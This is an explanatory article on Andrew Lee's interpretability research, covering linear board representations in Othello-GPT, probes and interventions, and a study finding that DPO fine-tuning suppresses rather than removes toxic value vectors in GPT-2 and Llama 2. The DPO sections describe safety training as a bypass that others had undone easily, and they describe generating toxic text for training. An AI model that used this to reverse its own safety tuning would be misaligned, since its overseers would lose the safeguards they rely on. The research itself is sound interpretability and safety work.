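# Andrew Lee's research on linear world models and on how DPO suppresses toxicity

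## Who Andrew Lee is and what his experiments measure

Andrew Lee is a machine-learning researcher at Harvard University, not the philosopher Andrew Y. Lee. He works in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the quantities it computes between input and output. His work since 2023 has followed two lines of research. The first began when he and two colleagues showed that a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello encodes the state of the board in a form that researchers can decode with very simple arithmetic. The second began with a 2024 study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which concluded that fine-tuning against toxic text bypassed rather than removed the model's capacity to produce it. Later experiments, including some of Lee's own, revised both findings.

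### Career

According to his curriculum vitae, Lee earned degrees at Northwestern (2013) and the University of Michigan (2015), wrote software at Ford, and worked from 2017 to 2020 at Clinc, an Ann Arbor company that builds virtual assistants for financial institutions. In 2020 he started a PhD at Michigan under Rada Mihalcea, who works on natural language processing. The early entries in his *Publications* (2026) are mostly applied: dialogue systems, language technology for mental health, and a critique of software meant to identify empathy in text.

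Interpretability work first appears on the list in 2023, with *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which reported the Othello result. According to the paper, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discovered the linear encoding and the simple way of editing it. Lee ran all the experiments, led the writing and found several further results.

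From May to October of the same year, Lee was an intern at Meta, where he worked on preference optimization, which means fine-tuning a language model on judgements that one answer is better than another. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended the Cringe loss, an existing method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, to pairs of answers. They did this by adding a soft margin, which fades out the training signal once the preferred answer is sufficiently more probable than the other. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, their version beat both PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Lee therefore knew DPO as a competing method before he studied what it does inside GPT-2. That study appeared in January 2024, a month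 after the Cringe paper.

In 2024 Lee received one of 50 grants that OpenAI awarded from 2,700 applicants to its *Superalignment Fast Grants* programme. The programme put $10 million into technical research on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems, including interpretability. He defended his thesis that June and moved to Harvard in September as a postdoctoral fellow with Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who lead the university's Insight + Interaction Lab, according to Wattenberg's Harvard profile. Wattenberg had already co-written both the Othello and the toxicity papers with him. Lee's curriculum vitae, which includes entries from 2026, lists the Harvard post as his current one. He was also programme chair of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at two of the field's main conferences, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026.

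### The question behind both lines of work

In the abstract of his thesis, *Interpretability, Controllability, and Expressivity in the Age of Language Models* (2024), Lee argued for studying what a network represents together with how training changes those representations. He wrote that language models are "full of human-interpretable representations of concepts" and that these representations have a causal role in the models' predictions, so changing them changes the output in predictable ways. Once researchers know that role, they can watch how the representations change during fine-tuning and use those changes to explain the new behaviour. They need to establish the causal role first because a change in a representation that played no part in producing the output would not explain the behaviour.

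Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) also had a practical motive for their toxicity study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They noted that other researchers had undone this kind of fine-tuning surprisingly easily, and wanted to find a mechanism that would explain why.

More recently, Lee was last author on *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether better representations make later training work better. The researchers trained transformers to solve scrambled Rubik's Cubes. Some of the models were first trained to predict the colour of every square after a run of random moves. The researchers could read the state of the cube more accurately from these models' activations, and these models gained more from a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only solved cubes.

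Across 41 models that differed only in the amount of extra pretraining, the correlation between how accurately the cube's state could be read and how much reinforcement learning helped was 0.80 on the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 on the 3×3×3. Without the seven models whose cube state was hardest to read, the correlations rise to 0.94 and 0.84. Gupta and colleagues argue that those seven are a special case because they solved the small cube too rarely for reinforcement learning to have any success to reward, and started so low on the large cube that almost any training helped. That is plausible, but the strong correlation on the large cube depends heavily on excluding them. The models whose cube state was easier to read had also had more pretraining, which may have helped in ways that the reading does not capture.

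Lee's aims are known mainly from his papers and talks. In *Talks* (2026) he lists a 2025 lecture titled "Understanding Representations to Understand Phenomena", which is probably his most compact statement of his research programme. He has written about AI safety briefly and in general terms. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 meeting, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote that the current lack of understanding of neural networks causes significant problems for safety and science. They also wanted the meeting to discuss the field's dispute between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches".

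### The residual stream, and a concept as a direction

The networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Tokens are pieces of words in a language model and single moves in the Othello model. Each vector has 512 numbers in the Othello model and 1,024 in the version of GPT-2 used in the toxicity study. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, eight in the Othello model and 24 in GPT-2.

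Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence. The MLP, a block of many simple units called neurons, then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector from the current one and adds it on:

- vector after attention = vector before + output of attention
- vector after the MLP = vector after attention + output of the MLP

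The residual stream is the running total at each token position. After the last layer, a final step converts this total into probabilities for the next token.

Because the stream is a sum, any measurement that takes a weighted sum of its values can be split into one share for each component that contributed. Nanda and colleagues gave this as the reason interpretability researchers care so much whether a concept has a linear representation, meaning a direction in activation space that represents it. If it does, they can trace the measurement back to the parts of the network that produced it.

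In a toy model whose residual stream has only two numbers, the direction (0.6, 0.8) might represent "this text is in French". Multiplying each number in the stream by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives the dot product, which is positive for French and negative for another language.

| | Vector | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
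| Attention output | (−4, 0) | −2.4 |
| MLP output | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| Residual stream (the sum) | (−3, 1) | −1.0 |
| Stream plus 3 × the direction | (−1.2, 3.4) | 2.0 |

The reading of the stream is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.0, so the text is not in French. The readings of the three components also add up to −1.0, and the minus sign comes from attention. Adding three times the direction, which is (1.8, 2.4), moves the stream to (−1.2, 3.4) and makes the reading positive, at 2.0. The reading rises by exactly 3 because the direction has length 1.

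The effect on another concept depends on the angle between its direction and the French direction. Along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the French direction, the reading stays at −3.0. The reading for a concept along (1, 0) would have unintentionally moved from −3 to −1.2. Tests of a single concept miss such side effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticised the field's habit of judging the quality of features one at a time, as if they were independent.

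### Probes and interventions

In a real model, researchers do not know the direction in advance, so they usually look for it with a linear probe. They run the network on many inputs, save the residual stream at some layer, and label each saved vector with the fact of interest. They then train the probe as a classifier, which finds weights whose dot product with the stream is high when the fact holds and low when it does not. For a question with three possible answers, the probe has three sets of weights and picks the answer with the highest dot product. The researchers then test the probe on inputs not used in training.

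The probe has to be simple, because a more elaborate classifier might compute the answer from the activations or memorise it, and its accuracy would then reflect the classifier's abilities rather than the network's. Nanda and colleagues raised this concern, and also noted that a probe can only test for categories its designer thought of. In the Othello case, the linear encoding became visible only when the researchers labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

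Even a perfect probe establishes only a correlation, so it can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. French and English words have different embeddings, for example, so a probe could probably identify the language of a text at many layers, even if nothing later in the model used that information. A probe that sorts examples correctly also doesn't guarantee a direction that a researcher can push activations along. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes between these two properties, since a linear classifier may separate classes even when no single consistent direction leads from one to the other.

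An intervention tests for cause. In the form that Nanda and colleagues used, it is the last row of the table on a larger scale:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the residual stream, w is the probe's direction and α sets the strength of the push. The researcher chooses a fact to change, for instance making a certain square on the board empty, and works out what a model that represents the changed fact should output. The researcher then applies the push, runs the remaining layers, and counts the differences between the actual and expected outputs. This count is compared with the number of differences from the same expected output when the activations are left unchanged. If the push removes most of the differences, the later layers respond to that direction. In the Rubik's Cube study, Gupta and colleagues also removed the residual stream's components along the directions for the old state before adding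 the direction for the new one.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello model changed its predictions only when they intervened on enough layers. They guessed that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream alongside the edit, or that later layers may undo the edit, as other researchers had seen in language models. An intervention that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. A successful intervention shows that the direction can change the output, but it doesn't show whether the network also reaches the same output in other ways.

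### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases to the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in their activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact version, in which a hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept present. The idea goes back to 2013, when Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that a language model's word vectors could be meaningfully added and subtracted. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

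In 2023 Nanda and colleagues called the linear representation hypothesis highly consequential if true, and still controversial. The debate has since moved towards what the hypothesis claims. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the version in which every feature has its own clean and universal direction is almost certainly false for transformer language models, though directions approximate some concepts well enough to be useful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the usual wording is falsifiable, and proposes that every claim of linearity should specify the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and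 the data.

Whether a representation is linear depends on how the feature is defined. In an example Wattenberg contributed to the Othello paper, a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

Lee has grown more doubtful that linear directions fully describe a model's representations. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, objected that a "bag of linear directions" leaves out how concepts relate to one another. They pointed to a small transformer that Lee and other colleagues had trained to multiply numbers. Its representations of the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, arranged by whether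 the digits are odd or even and by their remainder on division by five. One can read the digits well enough using a separate direction for each, but a list of those directions doesn't show this arrangement.

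## The linear board inside Othello-GPT, 2022 to 2026

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs far from the square played, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

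In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as A4 or H6, without the rules or a view of the board. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible play, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

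They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for probes on an untrained network. Adding one hidden layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7% on the trained network but hardly helped on the untrained one.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in many small steps of gradient descent until the probe's output changed to a different state for one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach.

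They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way", which made Othello-GPT an apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the probe might have computed the board itself. The edits make it unlikely that the probe did the whole computation, since the predicted moves changed along with the probe's reading, but it could still have done the last step.

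### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda discovered that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Black normally moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so the label of a disc that isn't flipped switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. One clue was a neuron in layer 5 that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves.

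Algebra shows why a linear probe for colour fails on such a model. Let u be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If a black disc is coded as +1 and a white disc as −1, the disc's colour is u × p. A linear probe with access to u and p can only compute a score of the form au + bp + k, where a, b and k are constants, and that score must be positive for black and negative for white.

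| Disc belongs to | To move | Colour (u × p) | Probe's score | Score must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move (u = +1) | Black (p = +1) | Black | a + b + k | positive |
| Opponent (u = −1) | White (p = −1) | Black | −a − b + k | positive |
| Player to move (u = +1) | White (p = −1) | White | a − b + k | negative |
| Opponent (u = −1) | Black (p = +1) | White | −a + b + k | negative |

Adding the first two scores gives 2k, which must be positive. Adding the last two also gives 2k, which must be negative, so no linear rule can satisfy all four cases.

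A probe needs only two hidden units to tell black discs from white ones. The sum u + p is 2 or −2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, so one unit can respond to positive sums and the other to negative sums. The 2022 probe probably did something like this, which would make the non-linearity a property of the probe and its labels.

The algebra assumes that the residual stream has directions for ownership and turn but no separate direction for colour, and the measurements fit that assumption. Nanda and colleagues compared probes on the same trained model, using the best layer for each kind. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75.0% accuracy, and non-linear ones reached 98.7%. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%.

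Even the 75% did not come from tracking flips, the hard part of the game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a linear classifier could predict the board from a record of who had played where and how long ago, ignoring all flips. When squares were labelled by colour, the record alone gave 76.8% accuracy, and adding the model's activations left it at 76.7%. When they were labelled mine and theirs, the record alone gave 80.8%, and adding the activations raised it to 98.9%, so the relabelled probe recovered most of what flips contribute.

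The new directions also made editing much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer. Across 1,000 test cases, the model then made 0.10 errors on average, against 0.12 with the older gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. The difference between the two methods is too small to matter much, but adding a vector allows far less freedom than gradient descent to force the output in some unnatural way.

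Others have since reproduced the main result. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and obtained nearly perfect edits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without supervision, reporting up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

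### What Lee found with the new directions

Lee's own work in the 2023 paper showed how the model detects empty squares and that it represents flipped discs separately, and gave evidence that it has more than one way of finding legal moves.

Empty squares are the easy part of the board. A square never becomes empty again after someone plays on it, so the model can identify the empty squares from the list of moves alone. Lee calculated, from the weights alone, what the first layer's attention heads write into the residual stream when a given move appears earlier in the game. He compared that vector with the probe's direction for "this square is empty". If the heads were recording that a square had been played, the two should point in opposite directions. They nearly did, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over 60 squares, where −1 means exactly opposite.

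Consistent with this, a probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% right after it. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. This suggests how the model distinguishes "mine" from "yours", since a head can find a player's moves by attending to every second position, without determining which player is black.

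Lee's less expected result was that linear probes could detect which discs had flipped, or changed colour, on the latest move. Few discs flip on any one move, so he scored the probes with F1, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, and they reached 97.13 out of 100. He then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc and checked whether the model predicted moves as if the flip had not happened. Errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, so the direction affects the output, though this edit worked less completely than the edits to ownership.

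A person would probably use flips to update the board one move at a time. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game because each update needs the finished board from the previous move, which would take about 60 layers, and the model has eight. Nanda and colleagues therefore treated the flipped representation as a hint about how the model computes the board and left the rest of the mechanism unexplained.

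Lee's third finding limits how much of the model's predictions the board can explain. If the model always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Lee compared the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 squares correct with the earliest at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when he required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

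Lee suggested that because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, the model can use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. But the board still matters at that stage. When Lee edited the model's internal board in positions after move 30, errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. The model may have several circuits for the same task, or it may make a rough guess in early layers and correct it later using the board. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. Lee could not tell whether the model used the board less because it had shortcuts, or learned shortcuts because it had trouble with the board.

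Nanda and colleagues took the change of labels as a general warning about the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Someone looking at a board would naturally label the pieces black and white, but mine and yours are simpler for a model that has to predict both players' moves, since the same rule of legality then works on every turn. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, so its failure is weak evidence that a representation is non-linear. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues give another possible reason for failure in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). When a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe may be unable to recover them even if the network represents them linearly.

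### Whether the board is a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the original experiment, later proposed a definition of a world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). Under their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal state to a simplified state of the world. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same information directly from the input. Good performance isn't enough, since a lookup table could play noughts and crosses perfectly. The definition also doesn't require the network to simulate the results of actions.

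By this standard, Othello-GPT's record of empty squares is unimpressive, because it is a linear function of the list of moves. Ownership of the occupied squares counts for more. It can be recovered linearly from the activations, Garg's comparison indicates that simple facts about the moves aren't enough to recover it, and the edits show that it affects the output.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, claims that the network has a hidden model of the game's rules as well as its board. The probes show that the network arrives at the right board, but not whether it does so by using anything like the rules of Othello.

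*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) offers evidence against the stronger claim. It tests how a trained model extrapolates from a small amount of new information, since a model organised around the board should generalise according to the board. In Othello, the models tended to generalise according to the set of legal next moves instead. This is compatible with the probing results, because a network can compute the board and use it for one task without relying on it when it learns another. But it gives less reason to expect that new skills will automatically build on the board.

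### A collection of local rules

In 2024 Lin and colleagues proposed that Othello-GPT computes its board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board, with no general procedure for flipping discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends this work and gives an early-layer neuron as an example. If a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule doesn't check who owns B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong and other parts of the network will have to correct it. It also applies to only one stretch of one row, whereas a programmer would write one rule that covers every line on the board.

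Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they trained a small decision tree to predict how strongly it would activate, using at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the model's predictions largely intact, while removing the neurons made the predictions much worse.

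Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move can be legal because of discs along a diagonal, for example, or along a row. The researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in most positions the model still gave the move a substantial probability, which the researchers took as a sign that they had missed other mechanisms.

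Part of what they missed may be more general than a local rule. They cite Maar (2025), who found "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, also describes flips more generally, by the direction of the line, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the line's end.

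The dispute is mostly about how the model computes the board from the moves, but much of the rule-based evidence is about what the model does once it has a board. The neurons that Singh and colleagues explained best are in layers 5 and 6, after the board is largely complete, and the rules for those neurons describe which player's discs are on which squares. A model can therefore have both a linear board and many local rules. The local rules matter more for reliability, since a set of approximate rules could fail on unusual games where a general procedure would not. Garg's test doesn't settle the dispute either, because he compared the model with a record that ignored flips completely. He notes that a baseline with approximate rules for flips would score higher and leave less for the model to add.

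### Whether a better world model helps later training

Othello-GPT developed its internal representation of the board as a by-product of predicting moves. In the Rubik's Cube experiments, Gupta and colleagues instead trained some models to predict the state of the cube explicitly. This made the state easier to read and the models easier to steer. When the researchers replaced the internal cube state with a different one, these models chose a good move for the new state more often than models without that training.

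On the 3×3×3 cube, models with ordinary training solved 14.7% of test scrambles before reinforcement learning and 16.9% after it. Models first trained to predict the cube's state went from 23.5% to 27.9%, and models that learned both tasks together went from 25.7% to 29.6%. State prediction roughly doubled the gain from reinforcement learning, but most of the final advantage was present before reinforcement learning began. With a fixed amount of training data and long training, accuracy peaked when only an eighth of the data went to predicting states.

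*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about generalizing this result. In two interactive text environments, agents learned to predict either the correct observations or mismatched ones, and in another condition they received random rewards. Training on correct observations greatly improved the agents' predictions but had much less effect on how many tasks they completed. A cube solver can hardly choose a good move without tracking the cube, so it may be an unusually favourable case.

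### 192 directions from fewer parts

The 2023 probe has a separate direction for each combination of 64 squares and three states (mine, yours and empty), or 192 directions in all. Nothing in the probe indicates that "C4 is mine" and "C4 is empty" concern the same square, or that "C4 is mine" and "F6 is mine" concern the same state. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues asked whether these directions could be built from shared parts. They used tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way to combine roles with whatever fills them. Here the roles are the squares, and they are filled by the three states, which the paper calls colours.

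Their probe gives a score to each square s and colour c:

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

Each square has an embedding rₛ of 52 numbers and each colour has an embedding f꜀ of two numbers, and both stay the same in every game. At each position, the probe uses a linear map to compute a new binding matrix B, with 52 rows and two columns, from the residual stream. Multiplying B by a square's embedding gives two numbers about that square. The probe takes their dot product with each of the three colour embeddings and picks the colour with the highest score. Two numbers are enough for three colours because one can separate empty from occupied and the other can separate mine from yours.

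The original probe has 192 × 512 = 98,304 parameters. The new one has 56,582 (3,328 for the squares, 6 for the colours and 53,248 for the map that produces B) and still reaches 99% accuracy. To check whether any compression would do as well, the researchers compressed the old probe to the same number of parameters with a standard method that keeps only its most important dimensions. The compressed probe reached only 85%.

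To edit the board, the researchers changed the part of B that ties a square to its old colour so that it pointed to a new one, then converted the change back into a vector in the residual stream. The average number of errors was close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once, and the old linear probes did equally well. They tried a range of edit strengths for each test case, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

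They could also recover the old directions from the new probe. For a fixed square and colour, the score is an ordinary weighted sum of the residual stream, so the probe's parameters imply one direction for each of the 192 combinations. With 64 numbers per square, these directions matched the independently trained 2023-style probes almost perfectly, but a probe of that size is large enough to store all the old directions in another form. A probe with 56 numbers per square is too small to do that, and the match was still close, which makes it the more informative test.

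The square embeddings also reflected the board's layout, which nobody had given the probe. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the embeddings were also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their embeddings were. That figure was 24% when the researchers replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the game positions and the probe's design, but much of it seems to come from Othello-GPT.

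The 2023 finding that the board can be read and edited linearly still holds. The new probe is also linear in the activations, and the old directions still work. But a list of separate directions is not a full description, because it leaves out what those directions share. Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that Othello-GPT multiplies square and colour vectors or stores them separately. Their results support that caution, since a second version of the probe, which splits each square into a row and a column, also read and edited the board almost perfectly. For both versions, the researchers had to choose the parts in advance, so the 2023 warning about preconceptions now applies to the choice of structure as well as labels.

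## How DPO suppressed toxicity in GPT-2 and Llama 2, 2024

The Othello work used probes and interventions to find out what a trained network represents. In their 2024 toxicity study, Lee and colleagues used the same tools on language models before and after fine-tuning to see what had changed. The first preprint, in January, covered only GPT-2 medium. The version published at ICML in July added Llama 2, a newer seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and part of the explanation for GPT-2 did not apply to it.

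### An MLP layer as a sum of vectors

The study depends on a way of reading MLP layers set out by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Each neuron has a key vector k, its input weights, and a value vector v, its output weights. The dot product of k with the residual stream x determines how strongly the neuron activates, and the neuron then adds that multiple of v to the stream. The layer's output is therefore a weighted sum of value vectors:

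MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here σ is the activation function and mᵢ is the activation of neuron i. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, which makes 98,304 value vectors. These vectors are the same for every text, and only the activations depend on the input.

A neuron's value vector v can be compared directly with the vector t that the model uses for each token in its vocabulary. A neuron with activation m multiplies the token's probability by exp(m × t·v), before the model rescales its probabilities to add up to one. If t·v is 2 and m is 0.5, the factor is exp(1), or about 2.7. If m is zero, the factor is 1 and the neuron has no effect. The calculation leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output.

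Ranking the vocabulary by t·v gives the tokens that a neuron promotes. Geva and colleagues found a GPT-2 neuron whose top tokens included "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". But in a sample of GPT-2's value vectors, annotators could match only 37% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Geva and colleagues also used value vectors to reduce toxicity. When they increased the activations of ten value vectors that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Lee and colleagues instead looked for value vectors that promote toxic words.

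### Finding the toxic directions

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic, using 561,808 labelled comments from a public dataset. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens in a comment. After training on 90% of the comments, it classified 94% of the rest correctly. That accuracy would be less impressive if most of the comments were non-toxic, because a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would then also do well.

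The researchers then ranked every value vector by its cosine similarity to the probe's direction and kept the top 128. The closest match in GPT-2 was neuron 770 in layer 19, which promotes swear words, "garbage" and "trash". A neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". The probe's single direction therefore seems to combine several kinds of hostile language. The researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard method for summarising a set of vectors, to find the main directions the 128 vectors share.

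To test whether these directions affect the output, Lee and colleagues subtracted them one at a time from the last layer's residual stream as the model generated text, much as in the Othello work. The models continued 1,199 prompts from the "challenge" subset of *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a collection built from the first halves of sentences on the web. This subset contains prompts that lead language models to produce extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an automatic rater from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

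Two other measures, perplexity and F1, test whether the models still wrote normally. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, here from Wikipedia. A perplexity of 21.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely tokens. F1 measures how much the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence overlaps with the real one.

| | GPT-2 toxicity | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 F1 | Llama 2 toxicity | Llama 2 perplexity | Llama 2 F1 |
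|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.453 | 21.70 | 0.193 | 0.359 | 6.10 | 0.227 |
| Minus the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 | 0.256 | 6.52 | 0.225 |
| Minus one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 6.52 | 0.225 |
| Minus the main shared direction | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 6.50 | 0.225 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 | 0.138 | 6.59 | 0.194 |

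Every subtraction made the text less toxic. The researchers chose how much to subtract so that perplexity would be close to its level after DPO, which makes the rows roughly comparable. But subtracting a fixed amount of a value vector at every token is different from switching its neuron off, so the test doesn't measure how much toxicity the neuron normally causes. They also didn't report a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

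Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues treated the score as a probability, and they agreed with Perspective on 80% of the 100 GPT-2 texts they judged themselves. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the score on data that were half toxic, unlike any real collection of text. They also point out that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

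A score of 0.453 therefore means little by itself. The differences between rows are more reliable, if one version of Perspective scored them all. Nobody will be able to repeat the scoring exactly after December 31, 2026, Perspective's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Training with DPO

Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 pairs of preferred and rejected continuations, using Wikipedia sentences as prompts. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, produced by taking the most likely token at each step. For the rejected one, they used PPLM, which pushes a model's activations towards whatever a classifier detects, with their toxicity probe as the classifier.

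The same probe identified the toxic value vectors and helped produce the toxic training examples. DPO's effect may therefore have matched those vectors more closely than it would have if people had written the examples. Training stopped after about 6,700 pairs, once the loss on held-out pairs levelled off.

For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability of the preferred answer under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1.

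At the start the two models are identical, so P and N are both 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that training then makes the preferred answer 1.2 times as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely:

- β log P − β log N = 0.1 × 0.182 − 0.1 × (−0.693) = 0.0875
- σ(0.0875) = 0.522
- loss = −log 0.522 ≈ 0.65

Most of the improvement in this example comes from the rejected answer. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so a model can lower the loss by making toxic text less likely while hardly changing the probability of the preferred text.

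Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the formula in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on human preferences, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the original model. β sets how strongly drifting is penalized. They showed that β log P can serve as the reward for an answer, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

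DPO reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, while its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3 and its F1 barely changed. Llama 2's toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.138. Its F1 also fell, from 0.227 to 0.194, although the subtractions had left it almost unchanged. DPO therefore seems to have harmed Llama 2's ordinary writing more than GPT-2's.

Toxic words remained among the likely tokens after DPO. For the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the original GPT-2's most likely next token was a swear word. After DPO, the same word ranked third, behind "it" and "herself".

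### The toxic vectors survive

Lee and colleagues concluded in their abstract that capabilities learned in pre-training were "not removed, but rather bypassed". This conclusion combines three claims: the toxic vectors survive DPO, DPO works by keeping them from firing, and the capability is therefore recoverable. Each claim needs different evidence, and the paper supports some better than others.

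The finding that the vectors survived has the most direct support, because the researchers compared the weights before and after training. In both models, every parameter they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The average difference in norm was below 0.00001, except in GPT-2's output layer, where it was below 0.001. The key and value vectors of the toxic neurons changed as little as the other parameters.

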